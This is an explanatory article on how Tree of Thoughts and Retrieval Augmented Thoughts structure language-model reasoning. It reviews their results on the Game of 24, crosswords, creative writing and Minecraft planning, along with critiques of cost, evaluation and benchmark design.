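# How Tree of Thoughts and Retrieval Augmented Thoughts work, and where they fall short on complex tasks

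## What thought structures are and how they are compared with chain-of-thought

Tree of Thoughts (ToT) and Retrieval Augmented Thoughts (RAT) are two methods for helping large language models solve problems that take many steps. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Neither method retrains the model. Both call it several times and control what text goes into each call. In *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed several alternative next steps, rated them, and returned to an earlier point when the current line looked hopeless. In *RAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a model drafted all its steps first and then revised them in order, each against documents fetched by a search.

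Both methods are alternatives to chain-of-thought, a much simpler method in which the model writes out its reasoning once, from beginning to end, and then gives its answer. If a model can already reason in one sequence, when does it help to organise its reasoning from outside?

### From a direct answer to a chain of thought

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Ordinary generation doesn't delete tokens, so even if the model outputs a correction, the original line stays in the text that all later tokens depend on.

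In direct prompting, the user states a problem x and the model returns an answer y with no steps in between (the tilde means "drawn from"):

y ~ p(y | x)

A model that answers before it reasons has to settle on a solution in its first few tokens. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT yes/no questions, and over 95 percent of the replies opened with Yes or No. The justification came afterwards and had to fit that answer. When asked whether 9677 is prime (it is), GPT-4 said no and claimed that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When the researchers showed each model its own false claims in a fresh session, GPT-4 rejected 87 percent of them and ChatGPT 67 percent. They attribute the false claims to the model continuing a text that already contained the wrong answer.

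Chain-of-thought prompting (CoT) reverses the order. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples into the prompt, each with its steps ahead of its answer, and the model followed the pattern on a new question. One of their questions concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Direct prompting produced 27. With CoT the model first worked out 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. A later variant drops the examples and simply adds an instruction to think step by step. In symbols, the model writes thoughts z₁ to zₙ, each given the problem and the thoughts before it, and then the answer given all of them:

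zᵢ ~ p(zᵢ | x, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁)

y ~ p(y | x, z₁, …, zₙ)

A thought here is a piece of text, anywhere from a few words to a paragraph, that serves as one intermediate step.

The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting depended on the problem. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, it more than doubled the solve rate of the largest GPT and Google PaLM models of 2022. On one-step problems, the solve rate barely changed or fell. Wei and colleagues also tested two variants. In one, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the needed equation, to check whether the extra tokens alone explained the gain. In the other, it gave its reasoning after the answer, to check whether the reasoning still helped. Both variants did about as well as direct prompting.

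With CoT, the model still continues from its own earlier text. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a step-by-step instruction cut the error rate to 10 percent or less on questions about primes and 30 percent or less on questions about flight connections. But about 95 percent of GPT-4's remaining failures contained a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

Those models date from 2022 and 2023, but the effect persists in newer ones. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked long factual answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 models claim by claim. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. The larger models made far fewer unsupported claims to begin with, as the rate after a supported claim fell from 0.74 to 0.29, but a first mistake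 increased the chance of another by a larger factor.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain with checks and changes of course before answering, might escape this, but the evidence is split. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two small reasoning models finished solutions to competition problems as their opening step. The models answered 94.8 and 71.4 percent of the problems correctly when the solution was correct, and 28.5 and 37.0 percent when its key number was off by 1 or 10.

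*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a smaller disturbance. When an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 was inserted into the chain and left uncorrected, three versions of DeepSeek's R1 still reached the right final answer on 55 to 78 percent of grade-school math problems. The models rarely recovered from their own errors. The best case was the 8-billion-parameter R1 on GSM8K, where 15.6 percent of questions ended with a wrong chain and a wrong answer and 1.9 percent with a wrong chain and a right answer, a recovery rate of about one in nine. One likely reason is that the inserted errors were mostly in questions the model could solve, whereas it makes its own errors mostly on questions it can't.

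### Voting over many chains

The cheapest remedy is to start again several times. Self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced, samples k chains independently, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most frequent answer:

answer = the y with the largest count of chains i for which yᵢ = y

Voting over 40 chains per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The right answer does not need a majority to win the vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting still succeeds with a model that is right only 30 percent of the time, if the wrong answers scatter. Out of 40 chains, about 12 would agree on the right answer, which wins as long as no single wrong answer collects 12.

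Self-consistency's voting fails when the sampled chains make the same errors. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule of thumb that K samples with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. Forty chains with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore equivalent to about four and a half independent chains. The formula holds for averages and only approximates a vote. Self-consistency also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work for essays.

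### Trees and graphs

Self-consistency is already a simple thought structure, meaning a procedure that determines how a system generates, links and selects thoughts. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi et al., 2024) represents thoughts as nodes and the dependences between them as edges. In this representation, CoT is a single path, and self-consistency is several separate paths that start from the same question and are combined only by a vote. A tree can branch at any step, so two lines of reasoning can share their first half, and the system can drop a weak one early. In a graph, a thought can also have several parents, so the system can sort two halves of a list separately and then merge them.

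In a tree, the system compares states and returns to them. A state is the problem together with the thoughts so far, s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ]. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) strictly distinguishes "thought" from "state" because the usual phrase "intermediate reasoning step" can mean either. The distinction matters in practice because a thought can be a sensible next step even when the state it belongs to has no hope of leading to a solution.

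### Retrieval

RAT builds on a different idea, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search fetches documents similar to a query and places them in the prompt. The search compares embeddings. These are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get lists pointing in similar directions. If q is the embedding of the query Q and r that of a document R, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

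sim(Q, R) = (q · r) / (‖q‖ ‖r‖)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question "Where did the novelist Jin Yong take his doctorate?" has the embedding (3, 4), a biography of him has (4, 3), and a noodle recipe has (4, −3). All three have length 5. The biography's cosine similarity to the question is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and the recipe's is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so the biography goes into the prompt.

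A high-scoring text is on the subject but may still lack the fact in question. Wang and colleagues developed RAT because, in long tasks, the task description rarely gives enough clues to the facts that later steps will need. RAT therefore searches with the model's draft steps as well as with the task.

### What makes a problem complex

Nearly all papers in this field describe their tasks as "complex", but they use the word differently. For Cai and colleagues, complex problems require a system to track an intermediate state, obey constraints on each move, and cope with uncertainty. In the experiments, the word covers four separate difficulties, and a method that helps with one may not help with the others.

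Some problems are hard because they have many dependent steps. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes ten steps without error 60 percent of the time and twenty steps 36 percent of the time. Many of these errors are small. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong chains from LaMDA, another Google model, and found that 46 percent were correct except for a minor slip, such as a miscalculation or one missing step. Branching is an indirect way to fix such slips. Cai and colleagues cite a test on large-number arithmetic in which OpenAI's Codex scored 23.1 percent with CoT and 61.2 percent when it wrote a program and left the calculation to the computer.

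Other problems involve choices that the solver may have to undo, and a tree suits these best. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the opening 13 − 9 = 4 leads to a solution (10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24). The opening 4 + 9 = 13 looks just as reasonable, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24 even if every later step is correct. Yao and colleagues found that about 60 percent of GPT-4's chains in this game had already failed after the first step.

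Missing facts also limit ToT. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require background knowledge, GPT-4 scored 82 percent with CoT and 83 percent with ToT, and Yao and colleagues identified external knowledge as the limit. Exploring more branches won't supply a fact the model lacks, but retrieval may.

Finally, some answers are hard to check. A calculator can confirm that an expression equals 24, and tests can catch a faulty program, but there is no such test for a short story. In such cases, a method that produces several candidates depends on an evaluator, a further model call that rates each one. Extra candidates help only to the extent that the evaluator can tell which are better.

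Real tasks mix these difficulties, and a failure alone does not show what caused it. Cai and colleagues present their matching of failures to remedies as a hypothesis that still needs a controlled test.

### How the experiments keep score

The basic measure is the success rate, or accuracy, which is the share of problems for which the method's final answer is correct. Papers on programming usually report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. Only figures with the same k are comparable. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Wang and colleagues measured GPT-4 with direct prompting at 57.3 percent for pass@1 and 78.7 percent for pass@5. RAT reached 69.3 percent for pass@1, a gain of 12 percentage points over direct prompting. The paper gives this gain as 20.94 percent, which is the relative improvement.

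Best of k is the same measure outside programming, and it counts a problem as solved if any of k samples is correct. This assumes a perfect judge who always picks the correct sample. In the Game of 24 results of Yao and colleagues, a single GPT-4 chain succeeded 4 percent of the time, a vote over 100 chains solved 9 percent of the puzzles, and best of 100 solved 49 percent. Most of the improvement over a single chain therefore came from assuming the judge. If every puzzle were equally hard, 100 independent attempts at 4 percent each would solve 98 percent of them rather than 49 percent, so the chains must have failed repeatedly on the same puzzles.

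Comparisons measure resource use in tokens, model calls or dollars per problem. Tokens largely determine the price, while calls that must run one after another determine how long the user waits. In the same experiment, one chain used about 67 generated tokens per puzzle and ToT used about 5,500. A method that uses eighty times as many tokens as its rival gets many more chances to find a right answer, so its lead may come from those chances instead of its structure. Separating the two effects requires a comparison in which every method may use the same number of tokens, calls or dollars.

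## Tree of Thoughts on number puzzles, writing and crosswords

The central idea of Tree of Thoughts comes from early artificial intelligence. In the 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues began to describe problem solving as a search through a tree whose nodes are partial solutions and whose branches are moves that change them. Such a tree soon grows too large to explore in full, so the search needs a heuristic, a rough estimate of how promising each node is. Programmers wrote the heuristic for the chess computer Deep Blue by hand, and the Go program AlphaGo learned its own. Yao and colleagues instead asked GPT-4, in ordinary language, how promising a partial solution looked.

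Anyone who applies Tree of Thoughts to a new task has to decide how large each thought should be, how the model proposes thoughts and rates the resulting states, and in what order a program explores those states.

### The four choices

A thought should be small enough that the model can produce several good and varied versions, but large enough that the model can tell whether it helps. A whole book is usually too long to come out coherent, and a single token is too short to judge. Yao and colleagues used one equation as a thought in the Game of 24, a short plan in creative writing, and one word in crosswords.

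The generator can sample thoughts independently or list them. Independent sampling runs the same prompt k times from the current state:

z⁽ʲ⁾ ~ p(zᵢ₊₁ | x, z₁, …, zᵢ), for j = 1, …, k

Generating each thought separately suits long thoughts, because two paragraphs written this way are rarely the same. One-line thoughts would often repeat each other, so the model writes all k proposals in a single reply, where each new line can take account of the lines above it.

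A list avoids literal repeats, but *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* warns that it often varies less in substance than independent samples do, because models tend to fall back on a few high-probability ideas when they enumerate options. This could matter for the puzzle 3, 3, 8, 8, which *ARBOR* (2026), a study of errors in long chains, uses as the worked example in its Game of 24 prompt. The solution is 8 / (3 − 8/3), and its first step produces a fraction, so the search cannot solve the puzzle if the generator lists only whole-number moves.

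The evaluator can rate each state separately or vote among several. In a value prompt, the model looks at one state and returns a number or a label such as sure, maybe or impossible. Yao and colleagues wanted the model to base these ratings on a quick look ahead (5, 5 and 14 work, because 5 + 5 + 14 = 24) and on common sense (1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24). In a vote prompt, the model compares several states and picks the best, which is easier when quality is hard to score. A vote compares only the states in that prompt, so it can't rank them against states elsewhere in the tree.

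The fourth choice is the search order. The three founding experiments combined the options as follows:

| | Game of 24 | Creative writing | 5 × 5 crosswords |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thought | an equation | a writing plan | a word for one clue |
| Thoughts before the answer | 3 | 1 | 5 to 10 |
| Generator | list of proposals | 5 independent samples | list of proposals, requested 5 times |
| Evaluator | value, 3 ratings per state | vote, 5 ballots | check of every open clue |
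| Search | breadth-first, b = 5 | breadth-first, b = 1 | depth-first, at most 100 steps |

### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Breadth-first search moves several lines of reasoning forward together. It needs a limit on the thoughts per state (k), the number of states to keep (b), and the number of steps (T).

1. Start with a set S₀ that contains only the problem.
2. At step t, generate up to k next thoughts from every state in Sₜ₋₁ and attach each thought to its state. The results are the candidates.
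3. Let the evaluator score every candidate.
4. Keep the b candidates with the highest scores as Sₜ and discard the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until t = T, then take the best state in S_T and have the model write out the answer.

This procedure is called beam search. A state that drops out in step 4 can't come back, so ToT never backtracks on the Game of 24 or the writing task. Its only protection against a wrong rating is the other states it keeps.

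Depth-first search follows one line as far as it will go. It needs a score threshold instead of b.

1. Generate next thoughts from the current state and sort them, most promising first.
2. Score the state that the first thought leads to. If the score does not exceed the threshold, prune the state, which removes everything that could have grown from it, and try the next thought.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, move into that state and start again at step 1.
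4. When a state has no thoughts left to try, go back to its parent and continue there.
5. Record an answer whenever a line reaches its full length.

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) gives an example of how many attempts backtracking can save. A problem has n steps, and each step goes right with probability 1/2. A single chain must get every step right, so it succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. For ten steps that is 1 in 1,024, and even 100 independent chains find the solution less than 10 percent of the time. A solver that recognises each wrong step and retries from the last good state needs two attempts per step on average, or 20 in total.

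They also proved that with a perfect evaluator, the solver needs to keep only the best state so far and sample from it until it finds a better one. Keeping several states therefore protects against bad ratings, but no strategy helps if the ratings are bad enough. If an adversary can shift every rating by up to a fixed percentage, some problems require a number of steps that grows exponentially.

### Working 4, 9, 10 and 13 to 24

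Take the Game of 24 with b = 5. The first state holds 4, 9, 10 and 13. These form six pairs, and each pair allows a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients, so there are 36 possible first moves. The generator's prompt contains one worked example and a request for next steps. GPT-4 replies with a list of equations, each followed by the numbers that remain. The list might include:

- 4 + 9 = 13 (left: 10, 13, 13)
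- 10 − 4 = 6 (left: 6, 9, 13)
- 13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10)

The evaluator then rates each candidate state as sure, maybe or impossible based on its remaining numbers. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the remaining numbers are 10, 13 and 13. GPT-4 tried (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 and 10 + 13 + 13 = 36, concluded that such big numbers can't give 24, and rated the state impossible. The program adds up three ratings per state and keeps the five states with the highest totals. If sure counts as 2, maybe as 1 and impossible as 0, a state with one sure and two maybes scores 4.

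Suppose 6, 9, 13 is among them. The generator might now propose 13 − 6 = 7, which leaves 7 and 9, or 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6. No operation turns 7 and 9 into 24, but multiplying 4 and 6 does, so a competent evaluator rates the second pair "sure". In the third step the generator proposes 4 × 6 = 24, and a final call combines the steps into one expression, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

The opening 13 − 9 = 4, followed by 10 − 4 = 6, also leaves 4 and 6. Classical search programs detect and merge such duplicates. ToT stores a state as a sequence of thoughts, so it treats the two routes as different states, and they can take up two of the five places.

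With b = 5, the search calls the generator once in the first step and up to five times in each later step. It uses more ratings than generator calls. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports about 70 nodes per puzzle, each rated three times.

An ordinary program can solve these puzzles without ToT. Four distinct numbers allow 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences of moves, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. *PEA* (2025) had models write code that enumerates the expressions and checks each one. With every model tested, this solved all 100 of the puzzles on which ToT had done worst. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 60 of them with plain CoT. The game is a useful test of whether a language model can search, but ToT's results on it are weak evidence about tasks for which a programmer could write a solver.

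### Results on the Game of 24

Yao and colleagues took 1,362 puzzles from 4nums.com, which ranks them by how long people take to solve them, and tested GPT-4 in May 2023 on those ranked 901 to 1,000. These are hard only compared with the rest of the list. According to Bud Ecosystem's *Game of 24 Dataset*, a copy of the puzzles with human results, 80 to 90 percent of people solve puzzles of about this rank, in 10 to 15 seconds.

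The direct prompt included five solved examples, and the CoT prompt added three intermediate equations to each. In another baseline, iterative refinement, the model could revise a direct answer up to ten times and was told after each round whether the answer was still wrong.

| Method (GPT-4, 2023) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 4.0% |
| Direct prompting | 7.3% |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9.0% |
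| Iterative refinement, up to 10 rounds | 27% |
| Direct prompting, best of 100 | 33% |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 1 | 45% |
| Chain-of-thought, best of 100 | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 5 | 74% |

In the ToT row with b = 1, the search follows a single line and never goes back, as in CoT, but the model lists several moves and rates them before it commits to one. This alone accounts for the rise from 4 to 45 percent. Following five lines instead of one adds the other 29 points.

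CoT's 4 percent average hides large differences between puzzles. If all the puzzles were equally hard, 100 chains per puzzle would have solved about 98 percent of them (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) instead of 49. Both observed figures would result if CoT could not solve 51 of the puzzles and about 8 percent of its chains solved each of the other 49. Difficulty surely varies more gradually than that, but most of the 51 failures must still have been very hard for CoT. A puzzle that each chain had a 3 percent chance of solving would go unsolved after 100 chains less than 5 percent of the time, so only about five of the 51 can have been that easy. Nearly every chain would fail on the rest, so another hundred chains per puzzle would have solved few of them.

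Direct prompting did better than CoT on a single attempt but worse over 100, because its successes were concentrated on fewer puzzles. It solved 33 puzzles, solving them about 22 percent of the time on average, while CoT's successes were spread thinly over 49. Self-consistency gained little from its 100 chains because it succeeds only when the right expression is the most frequent one, and on most puzzles that expression was rare or absent.

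Best of 100 is a realistic method in this game, unlike in most tasks, because a few lines of code can check whether an expression equals 24. The 100 chains also generated more tokens than ToT, about 6,700 against 5,500. ToT's 25-point lead over them is therefore the strongest result in the original paper.

Better search rules may not add much. Azarmehr and colleagues tested a variant that can return to any earlier state, favoring highly rated ones. With GPT-4, it solved 81 percent of the same puzzles, against 74 percent for ToT, and used about a fifth fewer tokens. But the variant was given two runs per puzzle, and a success in either counted. With 100 puzzles, the seven-point gap could also be due to chance.

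### Creative writing

The writing task has no right answer. The model receives four unrelated sentences and must write a coherent four-paragraph passage, ending each paragraph with one of them. Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* reproduces an example in which one sentence is "It caught him off guard that space smelled of seared steak." The others concern handstands, sign language as a defence against unwanted advances, and how differently people see one another.

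ToT used a very small tree for this task. GPT-4 wrote five plans and voted five times on which was best, then wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again. For the sentences above, three of the five votes went to a plan that built the passage around an unusual self-help book.

Yao and colleagues measured coherence on 100 such inputs. GPT-4, grading from 1 to 10, gave average scores of 6.19 to direct prompting, 6.93 to CoT and 7.56 to ToT. Some of the authors then compared pairs of CoT and ToT passages without knowing which was which. They preferred ToT in 41 pairs and CoT in 21, and found the other 38 similar. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 2 percent of the time.

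The human comparison is stronger evidence than the automatic scores, which came from the same model that wrote the passages and voted on them. ToT returns the passage that GPT-4 picks as the best of five, so a GPT-4 grader should favour it even if human readers see no difference. The human judges did see a difference, but they were also the method's inventors.

For prose, iteratively refining one draft seems to help about as much as ToT's choice among five drafts. GPT-4 reread the passage it had written directly and revised it up to five times, which raised the score from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above ToT's. Refining ToT's own passage raised its score to 7.91.

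### Crosswords

Mini crosswords need the deepest search of the three tasks. Each puzzle has ten clues, five across and five down, and a grid of 25 letters. Yao and colleagues tested 20 puzzles and counted correct letters, correct words and fully solved grids.

For crosswords, ToT uses depth-first search. At each state, the program turns the words already in the grid into letter patterns for the open clues. GPT-4 then proposes words and rates its confidence in each. The program prompts it five times, adds up the confidence for each proposal, and tries the one with the highest total first. The evaluator checks whether any word could still fit each open clue. If it rates any clue impossible, the program prunes the state and goes back to the previous one.

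In the paper's example, the grid has "tasks" in the first row, "motor" in the second and "salon" in the fourth. The clue for the first column is "To heap", and its pattern is t, m, blank, s, blank. No English word fits, so the program backtracks. The intended answer is probably "amass", which fits "motor" and "salon" but not "tasks". The rules forbid changing a placed word, so the search can remove an early mistake only by undoing the steps that came after it.

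| Method (GPT-4, 2023) | Letters | Words | Grids solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| ToT, best state chosen by an oracle | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| ToT without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| ToT without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

ToT got four times as many words right as CoT but solved only four of the 20 puzzles in full. With so few puzzles, the true rate of full solutions could be anywhere from about 8 to 42 percent. The lower rows come from ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a method to measure what it contributes.

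Backtracking contributed the most. Without it, the program kept filling in the most promising clue for up to 20 steps and could overwrite earlier words. It got only 20 percent of the words right. Even the full method depends on a long search. Azarmehr and colleagues list a result for ToT limited to 20 steps instead of 100, which got 39.5 percent of the words right and solved one grid. Their own method, using a similar number of tokens, got 50 percent of the words right and solved three grids.

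The oracle row shows a weakness in how ToT picks its answer. The program returns the deepest state it explored, or the first of these if several are equally deep. The search reached the correct grid in seven of the 20 puzzles, but this rule returned a different grid for three of those seven.

The evaluator caused a separate kind of failure. GPT-4 sometimes rated correct words impossible, because small crosswords are full of rare and obsolete words. For example, it took "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Pruning then removed the branch that contained the solution. When Yao and colleagues switched pruning off, the search found correct grids for four puzzles, three of which the full method could not solve within 100 steps. Most other results got worse, since the program wasted steps on hopeless branches. Yao and colleagues suggest retrieval as a remedy, because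 a dictionary would have shown that "agend" is a word.

### How much depends on the model and the task

GPT-3.5, the weaker model behind ChatGPT at the time, solved only 19 percent of the Game of 24 puzzles with ToT. To find out which role was to blame, Yao and colleagues let one model generate the thoughts and the other evaluate them:

| | GPT-4 evaluates | GPT-3.5 evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 generates | 74% | 64% |
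| GPT-3.5 generates | 31% | 19% |

Replacing GPT-4 as evaluator lowered the success rate by 10 to 12 points, while replacing it as generator lowered it by 43 to 45. The generator matters far more in this game, probably because the search cannot recover a move that was never proposed, but it keeps five candidates at each step and so can tolerate a few bad ratings. The crossword ablations suggest that the evaluator is the main limit there. Which role limits ToT therefore depends on the task, and studies that measure the evaluator's accuracy directly are needed to determine how accurate it must be.

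Later models show the same pattern. In *MDToC* (2025), ToT solved 56 percent of the puzzles with GPT-4o-mini, 74 percent with GPT-4 Turbo and 88 percent with GPT-4o, while CoT solved between 3 and 9 percent with each model. But Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026), in *Framework of Thoughts*, reran ToT with GPT-4o on the original 100 puzzles and got 63 percent. The two GPT-4o results differ by 25 points, as much as ToT and best of 100 did in the original experiment. Small differences between published ToT scores therefore mean little unless the prompts and settings match.

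ToT helped much less on ordinary benchmarks. Yao and colleagues tested a generic version, which votes for the best of five strategies and then the best of five solutions, on the word problems of GSM8K and the background-knowledge questions of StrategyQA. GPT-4 could already solve most GSM8K problems in one pass, and its accuracy rose from 86 percent with CoT to 90 percent with ToT. On StrategyQA, where missing facts limited its accuracy, it gained only one point.

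The large gains came on tasks for which the researchers had designed the thoughts by hand. They defined a Game of 24 thought as one equation followed by the remaining numbers, and chose to turn each crossword state into a set of letter patterns. Fricke and colleagues object that such structures don't carry over to new kinds of problem, and that it is unclear how much of a method's lead comes from lucky settings. They tuned ToT's settings on 200 other puzzles, which raised its score from 63 to 66 percent. Without stored results from earlier calls, the tuning would have cost $1,224.

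*Reason from Future* (2025) ran a small test of how such methods handle a changed task. It added the number 1 to each of the 100 puzzles, which left them all solvable because multiplying by 1 changes nothing. With GPT-4, the accuracy of Cumulative Reasoning, a later method that also builds up partial results, fell from 94 to 76 percent. A fifth number raises the count of possible first moves from 36 to 60, which alone may explain the drop. This fragility is easy to miss on the standard puzzles, where *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 100 percent on a set of 95.

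### What a puzzle costs

Yao and colleagues report that ToT generates 5 to 100 times as many tokens as CoT, depending on the task. For the Game of 24, they report that ToT costs $0.74 per puzzle, compared with $0.47 for 100 CoT chains. The $0.74 figure does not follow from the token counts listed with it.

In spring 2023, GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 generated tokens, according to both OpenAI's *Language models*, its price list at the time, and Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* (2023). With the token counts in thousands, the prices come to:

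100 chains: 6.7 × $0.06 + 2.2 × $0.03 = $0.47

ToT: 5.5 × $0.06 + 1.4 × $0.03 = $0.37

The price of the chains matches the published one, and the price of ToT comes out at half. The likeliest explanation is a misplaced decimal point in ToT's prompt tokens. Azarmehr and colleagues give 19,200 tokens per puzzle for ToT, prompts included. Subtracting the 5,500 generated tokens leaves 13,700 prompt tokens, almost ten times the printed 1,400, and with that number the price comes to $0.74:

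ToT, corrected: 5.5 × $0.06 + 13.7 × $0.03 = $0.74

If this is right, the dollar figure is correct and the prompt count is wrong. ToT generated slightly fewer tokens than 100 chains, but it would have used more than twice as many in total, and it cost about 60 percent more. The 100 chains can share a few copies of one prompt, while ToT has to resend instructions and examples for every state it expands or rates.

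ToT is also slow, because each step must wait for the ratings of the one before. When Fricke and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, a puzzle took 782 seconds with calls made one after another and 31 seconds with independent calls made in parallel. The cost was 29.6 cents either way. Storing and reusing the results of identical calls within a puzzle reduced the cost to 25.1 cents.

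## Retrieval Augmented Thoughts on code, mathematics and Minecraft planning

RAT supplies the kind of outside text that ToT lacked on the crosswords. It generates a single chain of thought, as CoT does, but treats it as a draft to correct. Wang and colleagues tested RAT on programming, school mathematics, planning in Minecraft, and writing.

### Drafting, searching and revising

For a task x, RAT works as follows.

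1. The model receives the task with an instruction to think step by step, and drafts a complete chain z₁, …, zₙ.
2. The program takes the first step, z₁, as the working answer.
3. It turns the task and the working answer into a search query.
4. The search returns the text that best matches the query.
5. The model reads the task, the working answer and the retrieved text, and rewrites the working answer.
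6. The program appends the next step of the original draft and goes back to step 3, until no steps are left.

With a star for revised text, round i looks like this:

Qᵢ = ToQuery(x, z*₁, …, z*ᵢ₋₁, zᵢ)

Rᵢ = the text retrieved with Qᵢ

(z*₁, …, z*ᵢ) ~ p( · | x, z*₁, …, z*ᵢ₋₁, zᵢ, Rᵢ)

ToQuery differs between tasks. For code, the program computes the embedding of the draft. For planning and writing, it makes an extra model call that asks for a short search query about the last few sentences of the draft. The revision prompt tells the model to correct errors, add missing details, and return the text unchanged if it is already right. In planning, the revised steps are the final answer, while in programming and writing the model uses them to write the full program or passage.

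In the last formula, the model rewrites all the steps so far, so a later round can still change an earlier step. But the next step comes from the original draft, which the model wrote before any correction. It may depend on a mistake that an earlier round has since removed, in which case the next revision has to correct that step.

### Why a drafted step finds more than the question

Minecraft players turn raw materials into tools and other items by following fixed recipes. One test task is to plan how to obtain a golden apple, starting with nothing. Plain RAG searches with the task description, which mentions only the golden apple. In Wang and colleagues' published example, this search returned pages on apples, golden apples, an enchanted golden apple, an enchantment command and a golden pickaxe. It returned nothing on wood, stone or iron, which the player needs first. RAT included the drafted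 steps in its queries and retrieved a separate, relevant page for each of the 13 steps in its plan.

A crafting table, the workbench that most recipes require, takes four wooden planks. ChatGPT's plan with CoT was to gather four logs and craft them directly into a crafting table, but the player must first cut the logs into planks. RAT would revise such a draft one step at a time. In the first round, the query concerns logs, and the retrieved page is consistent with the draft, so the step stays unchanged. In the second round, the program appends the step about the crafting table, so the query now concerns that item and the search can return its recipe. The model can then compare the recipe's four planks with the draft's four logs and add a step that turns logs into planks. A search for "golden apple" would be unlikely to return this recipe.

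A draft can be a good search query even when it is wrong. Asked for a timeline of the American Civil War, the model wrote that the war began on April 12, 1860, but the correct year is 1861. Searching with that sentence still leads to pages about the start of the war, which have the correct date. In this example, searching with the task itself mostly returned pages that left the date out.

Wang and colleagues also argue that documents often contain the facts needed for the intermediate steps of a hard question, even though the answer itself may not be in any document. They have the model revise its reasoning one step at a time because rewriting the whole chain at once may introduce errors into steps that were already correct.

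RAT was not the first method to search with generated text. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes several others, including IRCoT, which uses each new piece of a chain of thought as the next query, and FLARE, which generates one sentence at a time and searches when the model is unsure of the next one. RAT instead writes a complete draft before its first search. The survey gives latency as the main drawback of all such methods, because every round is a full cycle of retrieval and generation.

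### Minecraft plans

The planning test used 100 random tasks, from a crafting table up to an enchanting table, with GPT-4 as the model and two Minecraft reference sites as the retrieval source. MC-TextWorld, a text simulation of the game, checked whether each plan could run, meaning the player would have the necessary items at every step. More than ten annotators also compared pairs of plans, and the TrueSkill rating system turned their choices into scores.

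| Method (GPT-4) | Plans that could run | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 19.3% ± 2.1 | 20.6 |
| Chain-of-thought | 49.3% ± 3.1 | 25.8 |
| RAG, 1 document | 31.0% ± 5.3 | 25.0 |
| RAG, 5 documents | 33.0% ± 3.6 | 25.0 |
| RAT | 76.7% ± 8.0 | 29.4 |

The Minecraft result is the best evidence for RAT. A program checked the plans, and RAT scored 27 points higher than the strongest baseline, CoT, which had itself more than doubled the score of direct prompting. Plain RAG did worse than CoT, probably because it gave the model the recipe for the final item but left it to work out all the earlier steps. The task also suits RAT unusually well, because a plan fails if one recipe is wrong, the recipes are obscure enough for a model to misremember, and a website lists every one of them.

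The human ratings support the same ranking, but the percentages derived from them mean little. Wang and colleagues report a 42.78 percent improvement in the plausibility of plans, from a TrueSkill score of 20.57 to 29.37. TrueSkill gives every method an arbitrary starting score, here 25, and the same votes would have produced a much smaller percentage with a starting score of 100.

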